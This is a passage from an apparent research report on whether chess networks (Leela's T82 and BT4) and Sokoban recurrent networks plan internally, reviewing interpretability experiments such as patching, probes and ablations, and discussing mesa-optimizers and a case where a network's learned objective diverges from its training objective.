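The 2024 tournament's pairs of ratings with and without search are still the better source for the effect of switching search off. Monroe and colleagues did not enter their new network both with and without tree search in the same tournament, and a rating for the full engine from another source cannot be substituted. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a study of language models that play chess, quotes April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela from a public list of computer engines. Leela's 3444 and the searchless rating of 2374 come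 from different pools with different opponents and time limits, so the 1,070-point difference between them does not measure what Leela's search adds.

The 2026 results suggest that switching off the search will lose less Elo as networks improve, even if the search program stays the same. Playing from its policy alone, the new network is 278 Elo points stronger than the 195-million-parameter convolutional network that Leela had used in earlier tournaments. With full search, replacing the old network with the new one gained just over 100 points. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because they come from separate pools and frequent draws compress ratings among top engines. If the comparison holds, search adds less strength to the new network, presumably because it already makes some of the choices that the old one needed a search to find.

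## Look-ahead inside chess networks

The ratings of networks run without external search can indicate how much suppressing internal search would weaken play only if those networks do little or no planning themselves. Researchers can check this for Leela Chess Zero because anyone can download its networks, run one without the search program, and read or change its internal activations while it chooses a move. Those who have done so report that in some positions the network represents moves several turns ahead and relies on those representations to choose its move. They disagree about how general this ability is and whether it should be called calculation.

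### A vector for every square

Jenner and colleagues studied a Leela network called T82, a transformer that keeps a separate vector of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. In each of its 15 layers, 24 attention heads carry information between squares, and a feed-forward part then processes each square separately. The network scores a move using only the final vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the target square). Information computed on other squares can affect that score only if it reaches one of these two squares before the last layer. The squares a future move would use are therefore an obvious place to look for information about that move.

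Papers disagree about T82's architecture. Ruoss and colleagues, whose tournament supplied Leela's ratings with and without tree search, describe it as a convolutional network with 768 filters and 15 blocks. Jenner and colleagues give its full name as T82-768x15x24h and describe a transformer with a width of 768, 15 layers and 24 heads per layer. The Leela project has released networks of both types, and Ruoss and colleagues mention that no precise description of this one was available when they wrote. The matching numbers suggest that both papers describe the same network and that Ruoss and colleagues mislabelled it. In a tournament modelled on the earlier one, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek's *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* rates the transformer at 2268, close to the 2292 that Ruoss and colleagues found for Leela's policy network. If it is the same network, the network rated as having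 "no search" in the best-known comparison contains the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found.

### One puzzle through the network

These papers count each side's turn as one move, so in the knight puzzle the sacrifice on g6 is the first move, Black's capture is the second, and the rook's mate on h4 is the third. When the network is choosing the first move, the rook is still on d4, and h4 matters only because the rook will give mate there two moves later.

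Activation patching measures how much the network's choice depends on the information held at one place inside it. The method takes three runs:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and note the probability of the correct move.
2. Run it on a "corrupted" board, which differs by one small change that spoils the correct move, and save all the vectors.
3. Run it on the original puzzle again, but at one layer overwrite one square's vector with the saved one. Then let the remaining layers finish.

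If the correct move's probability drops sharply in the third run, the later layers depended on something in the overwritten vector. Jenner and colleagues measure the drop in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move.

In the example, the corrupted board differs from the original only at h6, on the file where the rook will give mate. As expected, overwriting h6 therefore has the largest effect in the early layers. In the late layers, overwriting g6 has the largest effect, which is also expected because the network reads the knight move's score partly from that square. In the middle layers, however, overwriting h4 has the largest effect.

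The same sequence appears on average across 22,500 puzzles. In layer 10, overwriting the target square of the third move lowers the log odds of the correct move by 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect among the 61 squares left in each puzzle after excluding the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves. These maxima average 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%. Using the maximum from each puzzle raises the comparison figure, so the contrast is conservative.

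The opponent's reply did not stand out in the same way. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding it does not make the first move look any worse. Still, a procedure that plays through a line move by move would probably depend on the reply.

### From h4 back to g6

One attention head, labelled L12H12, seems to carry much of the information about the rook's move from h4 to g6. Each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which set how much information each square takes from every other square. In L12H12, the weight that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's is the largest of the 4,096 in 29.8% of the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues set that one weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million such weights in the whole network. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than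 1.5, which is equivalent to its probability dropping from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the movement rules of the pieces. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads whose weights resemble knight moves, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They reasoned that if the network considers what a rook would do on h4, it might use the rook heads to do so. They therefore blocked everything those heads carry out of h4, except to the square the rook comes from. This hides the consequences of the move but leaves the move itself visible. They tested this on puzzles with lines longer than three moves, and in 60% of them the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for the wrong kind of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

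Finally, they trained a probe to name the third move from the network's vectors. Given the target square of the first move, it scores every square y with

h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t + c

where h_y is the vector of square y, h_t is the vector of the first move's target square, and U, V and c are learned. The formula copies the way an attention head computes its weights. After layer 12 the probe picks the right target square in 92% of held-out puzzles. The same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights manages 15%, so the probe cannot be solving the puzzles by itself. High accuracy shows that the information is present, while the patching and the zeroed weight show that the network uses it.

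### How the choice of puzzles shapes the numbers

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess and kept 2.5% of them, using a much weaker Leela network with 390,000 parameters as a filter. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10% and the opponent's reply at least 50%, while T82 gave each of the solver's moves at least 50%.

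The first condition removes puzzles that simple rules of thumb can solve. The second removes puzzles T82 fails to solve, since there is no reason to expect a network to represent a line it has not found. The third keeps only puzzles with a single predictable continuation, without which no probe could reach 92%. The researchers also filtered the corrupted boards. From a few hundred small changes per puzzle, they chose one that made T82 disfavor the correct move while hardly affecting the weak network. Their measurements therefore concentrate on whatever T82 detects and the weak network does not.

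This filter is a sensible way to find out whether look-ahead exists at all, but it gives little evidence of how often the network uses it. It also selects for sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the square the first move went to, usually capturing the piece there. In the other 17%, the effects are generally much weaker, and the single weight in L12H12 matters less than the other 4,095 together. In a post about the project, Jenner recalls that early results on ordinary tactics puzzles were noisy and often small. The mechanisms also seemed much rarer in random positions, and much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions, which add up over a game.

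The 1.88 figure can't be converted into a loss of playing strength. A fall of 1.88 lowers a move's probability from 90% to 58%, and a network that always plays its top choice would still play that move. Jenner and colleagues report effects on probabilities in selected puzzles, but no games played by a network with its look-ahead disrupted. Patching also inserts information from a different board, so the later layers receive misleading input as well as losing the correct input. These experiments measure reliance, meaning how much one trained network loses when its planning is disrupted. A network that had to learn chess without look-ahead might have found other ways to choose some of the same moves.

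### Longer lines and rival lines

Cruz extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, counting each side's turn as one move, so the seventh is the player's own fourth. On seven-move puzzles in which only the first two moves share a target square, a probe's accuracy falls steadily for later moves. For the seventh move, accuracy is low and only slightly better than that of a probe on a random network, and patching the move's target square has a small effect. Seven moves therefore seems to be the limit of the network's look-ahead, and the evidence for look-ahead to the third move is far stronger.

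Cruz also grouped puzzles by which moves share a target square, and the results varied greatly between groups. Patching the fifth move's square has a large effect if the fourth move captures on the square where the third move landed, but almost none if the fifth move recaptures on the fourth move's square. L12H12 is most active in lines that end in checkmate, while a neighbouring head plays a similar role in lines that don't. The heads seem to respond to a pattern of captures wherever it occurs in the line, whether at moves one to three or three to five. So the network apparently reuses the same mechanism for different stages of a line, but only in certain kinds of line.

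Internal search requires more than one line, so Cruz looked for positions in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% each. Each move also had to have a clear continuation, with no checkmate and no overlap among the important squares. Of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers alternatives, and it does suggest that the network represents the future of both lines. However, the probabilities of all moves must add up to 100%, so lowering one move's score automatically raises the other's probability. The result would look the same if the network evaluated each line separately and never compared them before the output.

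Newer work on a different Leela network fits that description. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximated every attention and feed-forward module of the BT4 network with a large set of simple features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each of the network's two most probable moves, they listed the 100 features with the most influence on that move's probability. The overlap averaged 7% of all features on either list, or about 13 shared features. In positions where the network was confident, the overlap was under 2%. In those positions, switching off one feature changed later features for the same move by 67% on average, and later features for the other move by 1.8%.

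BT4 thus seems to assess its candidate moves in parallel, on largely separate tracks, and to choose between them at the end. This follows partly from the design of the output, which computes each move's score from its own pair of squares. If each track also contains some look-ahead, as Cruz's experiment suggests for T82, the network would be doing something close to internal search as defined here. The search would be wide and very shallow, unlike a tree search that explores some lines more deeply depending on the position.

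This would still not make Leela a mesa-optimizer under the strict 2019 definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. Jenner thinks the network is quite unlikely to contain a general search procedure whose goal could be swapped for another, although the group did not look for one.

### Correct moves that the last layer discards

Sandmann and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to see what the network would play if it stopped early. They switched off every layer after a chosen point and passed the intermediate vectors to the output. The truncated networks played a tournament against one another and also played on Lichess.

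| Last active layer | Tournament Elo | Lichess blitz rating |
|---|---|---|
| none (input only) | 351 | 545 |
| 0 | 609 | 631 |
| 5 | 993 | 815 |
| 10 | 1082 | 860 |
| 11 | 1117 | 946 |
| 12 | 1356 | 1205 |
| 13 | 1670 | 1482 |
| 14 (complete network) | 2268 | 2099 |

Strength rises quickly up to layer 5, barely changes until layer 10 or 11, and then more than doubles. The late rise occurs at roughly the layers where information about the third move reaches the first move's square, as one would expect if look-ahead contributes to it. But the last layers also do many other things, and switching them off removes those too, so no row, including the final layer's 598 points, measures the value of look-ahead alone.

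In many puzzles, a network truncated at a middle layer chooses the correct move, but the complete network plays a different one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. They kept only puzzles in which the complete network finds the rest of the winning line once the first move is played for it. In 87% of these puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68% the complete network replaces the solution with a quiet move. Nearly half are checkmate puzzles.

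Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments to test whether look-ahead had failed in these positions, and found similar results. The third move's target square is again unusually important, and a probe identifies the third move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% for solved puzzles. Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 again lowers the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. In most of the puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention step and loses that rank only in the final feed-forward part.

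They suspected a learned preference for safety and tested this by steering, which means adding a fixed direction to the network's vectors during the forward pass. They computed directions that make the network more or less sensitive to properties such as king safety or the opponent's threats, using formulas from an old version of Stockfish to measure these properties. Making the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, just before the last layer, recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same intervention but failed 129 that it had solved before.

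The training objective apparently does not cause the forgetting. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93% of the search's visits went to the correct move, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution.

The steering result supports the idea of a safety preference, but the 71.7% overstates how well it isolates that preference. The same push also solved 34% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, where there was no discarded solution to recover. Puzzles reward sacrifices, so a bolder network will do better on them for more than one reason, and it may do worse in ordinary games. The forgotten puzzles are harder to dismiss. They show that a network can represent a winning line and still play another move, so wrong answers are poor evidence that a network has no look-ahead.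 Removing look-ahead also would not lower the network's score on those positions, since it already gets them wrong.

### Calculation or stored patterns

In the discussion under Jenner's post, a critic argued that none of this requires look-ahead. A network could learn that knight to g6 is often good if the black king is on h8, a white piece covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training it would learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the mate, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4. The critic calls this multi-move pattern recognition. Such a network must also keep track of h4, because the pattern only works if the rook can get there, so damaging h4 would hurt its play, as Jenner and colleagues observed. Real look-ahead would derive the same information by applying one general procedure to any position, whereas a store of patterns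 fails on combinations missing from its training data.

Jenner replied that these are two ends of a continuous range. A network might know the trick only for a king on h8, or also for its mirror image, or for any pawn that cannot safely capture, or for rook mates of every kind. Leela is probably somewhere in the middle. Jenner cited the attention heads as evidence that the network uses the same machinery for many kinds of position, and Cruz's finding that the same heads serve different stages of a line adds to that evidence. The critic, unpersuaded, answered that a pattern recognizer can also be built from general parts, such as a circuit that checks whether a bishop can reach a square. Cruz found evidence of longer lines but concedes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

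The critic later tried the network on composed chess problems, which are designed to defeat intuition. On about 1,900 problems with a single winning move, it found the right first move slightly more than half the time. Yet its value output gave White only about a 40% chance of winning in the mates it solved, and about 30% in those it missed, regardless of the mate's length. A player who had seen the mate would be nearly certain of winning. Jenner replied that these problems are probably so hard that the network often picks the right first move by luck, a possibility that the filter with the weak network was meant to reduce. Jenner also found it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength. The critic granted that the results fit a mixture of look-ahead and learned patterns, with the patterns accounting for most of the network's play.

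Two other findings support the critic. Monroe and colleagues report that many features inside their Chessformer network respond to tactical motifs such as forks and pins, and are most active on the squares involved. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which White can give mate in one with the queen. BT4 gives that move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing White's pawn on g2, which has no bearing on the mate, raises the queen move to 91.7%. A program that looked one move ahead and recognized checkmate would find the mate with or without that pawn. Lin and colleagues attribute the error to the network overvaluing defence, which resembles the safety preference in T82, so the mate may be another solution that the network computes but gives too little weight.

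By the definition used here, T82 looks ahead in the selected puzzles whether it learned a general procedure or thousands of special cases, so the dispute matters less for the proxy argument than for suppression. A general procedure might be removable, but thousands of patterns that each reach two moves ahead are hard to separate from knowing how to play chess.

### Observations that would separate the two readings

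The most direct test would be to train a network on many mates along the h-file but on no position where a bishop drops back to block one. A network that relies on stored patterns should still recommend the knight sacrifice when such a bishop first appears, while one that looks ahead should reject it, because it has already learned how bishops move and what a blocked check is.

The critic proposed a variant with two outputs, one that gives the best move and one that predicts forced mate. The experimenter would remove one tactical motif from the mate-prediction data but not from the move data. A network that looks ahead could follow its own move predictions to the end and detect the mate. The critic expects a network like Leela to fail almost completely. Jenner expects success for a narrow motif but is unsure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates. Jenner adds that success is more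 likely the more computation the two outputs share. This weakens the test, because shared patterns could then produce success without look-ahead.

The closest experiment so far withheld certain piece combinations from training, rather than tactics. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's best move after deleting every position with, for example, three white queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network fully solved 54.7% of puzzles containing such positions, close to its 58.8% on ordinary puzzles. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third at standard chess but fifth at Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank. On artificial boards with up to 15 knights, it usually made a legal move but matched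 Stockfish's best move only 2% of the time.

These results rule out a crude lookup of familiar boards, but they do not distinguish look-ahead from flexible pattern matching. A fork works the same way with a third queen on the board, so the puzzles may not have required any new tactic. A network that looks ahead correctly could still play badly on a board full of knights if it cannot evaluate the resulting positions.

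Another approach is to edit the network's internal features. In the position with the missed mate, Lin and colleagues took a feature that marks squares defended by Black's rook and copied it onto h7, where the queen would give mate. The probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%, and several features for an attack on that square stopped activating. The network had combined a false fact about the board with its assessment of a move, and a general procedure needs this sort of recombination. A more demanding test would insert a false fact about a square that matters only two or three moves later, in a combination absent from training, and check whether both the chosen move and the estimated chance of winning change accordingly. If only the move changed, the critic's reading would become more plausible.

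## Planning inside Sokoban networks trained without search

The chess network T82 learned from the results of a tree search, so it may have picked up its look-ahead from that search. Some networks trained on the puzzle game Sokoban use no search program in training or in play, yet they contain plans that reach dozens of steps ahead. Switching off external search would not affect these networks, since they have none, but clearing their stored plans cuts the number of harder levels they solve by more than half.

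### A puzzle with irreversible mistakes

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and a box pushed into a corridor can cut the player off from the rest of the level. Researchers often use the game to study planning because the damage from a bad push may not show until many steps later.

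Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, generated over a million levels, each with four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 grid whose outer ring is wall. The easy levels came straight from the generator. To collect medium levels, they trained a small network, wiped its memory before every move, and kept the levels it failed ten times. The hard levels are ones that a stronger network failed ten times. The small network solved about 95% of the easy levels, so most of those need no memory from one move to the next. The medium levels were selected because a network without memory failed them, which affects how to interpret several of the results below.

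### Trained by reward alone

Guez and colleagues designed DRC(3,3), a recurrent network that runs its three layers three times before each move. It keeps a memory between runs and between moves. The memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Each layer updates a square's numbers based on that square and its immediate neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the grid.

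Training gave the network 10 points for finishing a level, 1 point for each box pushed onto a target, −1 for each box pushed off one, and a small penalty for every step. After an action a, the training algorithm changes the weights in the direction

(g − v) ∇ log π(a)

where g is the reward that followed, v is the reward the network had predicted, and π(a) is the probability it gave to the action. Actions that turn out better than predicted become more likely. Nothing in this procedure simulates the game or compares lines of play, and no search supplies targets. One of the MuZero variants described earlier, which computed its targets from a search only one step deep, scored 0 in Sokoban. That result might suggest that the game can't be learned without deep search, but DRC(3,3) learned it.

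Guez and colleagues compared the network with others on easy levels it had not seen in training:

| Network | Design | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | recurrent, memory laid out like the board | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | no memory between moves | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | no memory between moves | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | imagines futures with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
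| LSTM(3,3) | recurrent, memory without a board layout | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | built in the shape of a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | built to imitate a classical planning method | 12% | 56% |

DRC(3,3) beat the three networks that had planning built into their design. It also did well on unfamiliar levels. Guez and colleagues trained it on levels with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% when they tested it on levels with seven.

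The DRC's lead over the ResNet is small on easy levels but larger on medium ones. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained both designs again on easy levels. Their DRC(3,3) solved 76.6% of medium levels and their ResNet 59.4%. This 17-point gap doesn't necessarily measure the value of planning, because the ResNet may plan too. It has more than twice as many parameters (3.07 million against 1.29 million) and many layers in which to work out a route before each move. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban.

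Guez and colleagues also tested whether DRC networks benefit from more time to compute. They made trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which left the board unchanged. Success on medium levels rose by about 5%. A simpler LSTM, whose memory has no board layout, did not improve. Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour: a planner should generalize to new situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra thinking time. They therefore counted the improvement as evidence of planning. But a collection of learned rules that takes several steps to settle might also improve with extra time.

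### Reading the plan and changing it

Under Bush and colleagues' stricter definition, a network plans if it forms sequences of future actions and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those sequences influence what it does. They trained their own DRC(3,3) network and looked in it for two kinds of information about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either value can also be "never".

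For each square, a probe from Bush and colleagues receives only the 32 numbers that one layer stores there and computes a score for each of the five answers. It has 160 parameters, too few to work out a Sokoban solution by itself. These probes did far better than similar probes that received the board instead of the network's memory. When they drew the answers for all squares as arrows, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets, though often with a mistake or a gap.

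The arrows also show routes growing forward from a box or backward from a target, sometimes several at once. In one level, the first route takes a box down a short corridor, but the box would then block the corridor and keep the player from reaching the side from which it must push next. Within a few runs of the layers, the network drops this route for a longer one that works. Bush and colleagues take such changes as evidence that the network evaluates plans. This evidence is weaker than the rest of theirs because it comes from examples in levels they built by hand.

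Bush and colleagues tested the influence of plans on behaviour more systematically by changing a plan and watching what the player did. They changed plans using the probes' vectors. If **w** is the vector a probe uses to detect "push right", then adding **w** to the numbers stored for a square should make the network treat that square as one where it will push right. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player to walk, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for a direction of movement to the start of the long one.

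In the last layer, this made the network take the long walk in 98.8% of cases and the long push in 80.6%. Random directions of similar size succeeded in 27.8% of walking cases and 4.1% of pushing cases. In the earlier layers, the intervention succeeded in at least 90% of walking cases, and in 56% and 73% of pushing cases.

The plans also appear in training at about the same time as the network begins to benefit from waiting. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. Copies with more readable plans gained more from standing still for five steps. This correlation alone would not prove much, since many abilities improve together during training, but it fits the intervention results.

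In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tried similar interventions on standard hard levels instead of handmade ones. When they changed the direction in which the network planned to push a box from its current square, the box was pushed in the new direction in 49.3% of cases. In many of the failures, the new push would have stranded the box. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. Changing the player's planned steps had much less effect, with a success rate of 20.7% even by this more generous count.

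The gap between this last figure and the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues found for walking may reflect large differences between the two experiments. Bush and colleagues altered several squares along a route, in levels with a ready-made alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues altered only one square and left the rest of the plan in place, where it conflicted with the change. In most of their cases, the network returned to a better plan once they stopped intervening, which suggests that it keeps recomputing its plan from the board.

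### Fifty steps ahead

The probes of Taufeeque and colleagues predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happen. Half of the easy training levels take no more than 30 steps to solve, so the network's plan can cover the whole solution. In T82, the evidence for look-ahead fades at about seven moves, counting both sides. Planning far ahead is easier in Sokoban, though, because there is no opponent whose replies could upset the plan.

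The plan is short and often wrong when a level begins, and becomes longer and more accurate over the next few steps. Standing still for six steps raised the network's solve rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, and helped most on levels with long solutions. On levels that the network solved only with this extra time, it otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, often blocking the way for the other boxes.

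At the start of some levels, the network moves the player in a small circle back to its starting square without touching a box. Although every step lowers the score, Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that training rewards this behaviour because it lets the network run its layers several more times before it pushes a box.

The researchers collected 13,702 such circles to test this idea. The plan was worse at the start of a circle than at comparable moments elsewhere. The probe's F1 score, which balances missed moves against false alarms, was 51%, compared with 68%. During the circle, it rose by 0.96 points per step instead of 0.60. Forcing the player to stand still for six steps at the beginning removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of steps standing still, the player then followed its original path for at least 30 steps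 in at least 60% of levels.

They also trained new versions of the network that could choose to stand still, with a smaller penalty than for walking. These versions replaced much of their circling with standing still, while the total time they spent circling or standing still stayed roughly the same. Some circles may still be accidental, but the tests together are good evidence that most of them give the network more time to compute. So even without an external search program, the network learned to use more computation on a decision when its plan was poor.

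### How the network builds a route

*Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) works out much of the procedure from this network's weights. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, 32 in each layer. Each channel is a grid of numbers, one per square of the board. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a strongly active square means that the player will push a box to the right from there. The network represents a route as a chain of neighbouring squares, each active in the channel for the direction the route takes next.

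The researchers examined all 96 channels and labelled 59 of them path channels. Of these, 20 hold the routes of boxes, 10 hold the route of the player, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, 8 mark objects such as targets, 8 pick out the next action, and 21 have a function that remains unclear.

Two boxes may need to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network handles this with separate short-term channels, for moves in about the next 10 steps, and long-term channels, for moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. The later move is stored in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over, and then passes to a short-term channel.

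The network starts building routes from both ends. When it receives the board, its input weights activate squares near each box, in the directions the player could push it, and squares near each target, working backwards from the direction in which a box could arrive. The network then has to join these first pieces into routes.

The network extends routes using small sets of weights that the paper calls plan extension kernels. One kind continues a route in a straight line. If a square is active in the box-right channel, this kernel activates the next square to the right. A matching kernel activates the previous square, so a route can also grow backwards from a target. Another kind lets a route turn by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. The straight kernels are stronger, so a route usually runs straight until something stops it. Walls, boxes and targets stop a route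 by adding negative input to the path channels, which cancels the activity that would otherwise spread into those squares.

The same connections also remove routes that lead nowhere. In one large test level, a chain growing backwards from the target reaches a junction. It could continue upwards, with the box arriving from above, or turn left, with the box arriving from the left. The upward branch dominates at first because straight connections are stronger, but it soon turns and runs into a wall. The wall makes the activity at the branch's last square strongly negative, and this negative activity spreads back square by square to the junction, where it weakens the upward option. The left branch then takes over and meets the chain coming from the box.

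When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activity near the wall to stay positive, the network kept the bad branch and planned a route through the wall. They repeated this test on sudden drops in activity across 512 Sokoban levels. Removing the negative signal prevented the drop in 85% of cases for long-term channels and 49% for short-term ones. They think the short-term figure is lower partly because negative signals in those channels also serve other purposes.

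One of those uses is choosing between routes. Short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another at the same square, so the strongest direction suppresses the rest. In a level where a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right or right and then down, both routes are active at first, but the slightly stronger one suppresses the other within about two steps. When the researchers set the connections between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

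Finally, the network turns the box's route into steps for the player. It copies the route into the player's channels, shifted by one square because the player must stand behind the box. It also adds a path from the player to the box. Other channels then extract the action at the player's current square.

The inhibition between directions was already in place after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Taufeeque and colleagues also found path channels and the same kinds of connection in four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random starting weights. The procedure therefore does not seem to be specific to one training run, although a different type of network might learn a different procedure.

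The researchers also used their understanding of the procedure to improve it. The original network fails on winding levels larger than 15×15 squares because activity fades as a route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let the network solve winding levels up to 25×25.

### What happens when the stored plan disappears

Taufeeque and colleagues tested how much the network relies on the path channels by clearing what those channels had carried over from earlier steps. At each step, they ran the network on the previous board with an empty memory and copied the result into the channels under test. Those channels then contained only what the network could work out from that one board, while all the others kept their full history. The network next processed the current board and moved as usual.

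The test used medium levels, of which the intact network solves 76.6%.

| Channels cleared | Number | Drop in solve rate | Levels still solved, if the drop is relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% (± 2.8) | about 32% |
| Random path channels | 37 | 41.3% (± 2.4) | about 45% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% (± 1.9) | about 69% |

The paper describes these figures as a percentage drop compared to the original network, which could mean a relative drop or a loss in percentage points. They are presumably relative, because the same appendix reports a "drop of 100.00%", with no levels solved, after replacing certain other parts of the network with their average activity. The original network solves only 76.6% of levels, so it cannot lose 100 percentage points. If the drops in the table were in percentage points, clearing all path channels would leave only 19% of levels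 solved.

Clearing 37 randomly selected path channels causes about four times as large a loss as clearing the 37 other channels. The comparison uses only 37 of the 59 path channels so that the difference cannot come from clearing more channels. The information that the network needs to carry from step to step is thus mostly in the path channels.

The experiment removes old plans, but the network can still make new ones. Before each move, the path channels still receive whatever the network can work out from the previous board in three runs of its three layers, and the network then gets three more runs on the current board. Each layer can extend a route by about one square from both ends, and the input weights reach several squares from a box or target. The open part of the board is only 8×8 squares, so the network can probably still find many of the shorter routes from scratch at every move.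 The 57.6% therefore measures the loss from forgetting plans, and a network that could form no plans at all might do even worse.

Other features of the experiment could make the figure overestimate what planning contributes. Besides storing routes, one path channel marks targets, another marks boxes and walls, and a third contains a signal that rises steadily as the level goes on. Clearing the channels removes this information too, although the network can recover the positions of objects from the current board. The resulting mixture of fresh and old memory did not occur in training, and may disrupt the network's behavior for reasons unrelated to planning. A network that loses its choice between two equally good routes may also switch back and forth between them, even if it can plan each one.

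The two groups of channels are not cleanly separated either. Taufeeque and colleagues note traces of future box moves in several unlabeled channels, and traces of the player's future positions in a channel that mainly marks objects. Part of the 10.5% loss may therefore also come from disrupted planning.

The drop in performance also depends on the choice of levels. The medium set consists of levels that were too hard for a network whose memory Guez and colleagues wiped before every move, so a network that loses its stored plans should do especially badly on them. The drop would probably be much smaller on easy levels, since the memory-wiped network solved about 95% of those.

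The ResNet has no memory between moves, yet it solves 59.4% of medium levels, compared with about 32% for DRC(3,3) after the loss of its stored plans. The ResNet learned to do without a memory during training, whereas DRC(3,3) lost part of its memory after it had learned to depend on it. Like the patching experiments on T82, the ablation measures only this reliance, not how well a network could do without planning. The ResNet's score doesn't measure that either, because evidence suggests that the ResNet also plans.

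### Whether the procedure is a search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues thought that the network probably did not search, though they had little confidence in this. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They saw the network replace one plan with another but found no sign of two plans present at once. A probe for the value of each plan failed. The thinking time a level required was also unrelated to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve it.

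The 2025 analysis supplied much of the missing evidence. It shows two routes active in the same memory, identifies the connections that determine which one is selected, and shows how a dead end weakens the route that led there. The procedure therefore meets this report's definition of internal search. The evidence is more direct than in chess, where nobody has shown that T82 or BT4 compares its candidate lines before the output.

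This search is nevertheless limited. The network works out a route for each box separately and has no single representation of a future board, whereas a textbook search program would represent the whole board after each imagined push and compare complete solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues use the term "transition model" for the part of the network that predicts the effects of actions, and it covers how a box moves from one square to the next and where it has to stop. They cannot yet explain how the network decides to leave one box and work on another, which is often the hard part of a Sokoban level.

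The network evaluates a route by the strength of the activity along it and has no separate score. To test which routes this favours, Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two unfinished routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares still to fill in. The network selected the longer route because the activity along it reached the target more strongly. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network selected the shorter route. It therefore selects whichever route connects first and most strongly. In normal play, this is usually the shorter route, since shorter routes take less time to grow.

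Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found a mesa-optimizer. Conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, repeat the claim but use the more cautious phrase "sort of a value function". The strict definition from 2019 requires an explicitly represented objective, and it is debatable whether the strength of a route qualifies. If it does, the network is also a small example of the mismatch between training objective and learned objective that worries safety researchers. Training penalized every step, but the strength of a route does not reflect its length. The two objectives agree in ordinary levels and diverged only when the network was given an artificial starting state.

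## Language models that answer without written reasoning

A large language model usually writes out its reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before answering a hard question. An experimenter can turn this off and make the model answer immediately. Comparing the two modes seems much like comparing AlphaZero with and without its tree search, so experimenters may draw the same inference about how much the model depends on planning.

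### Text as working space

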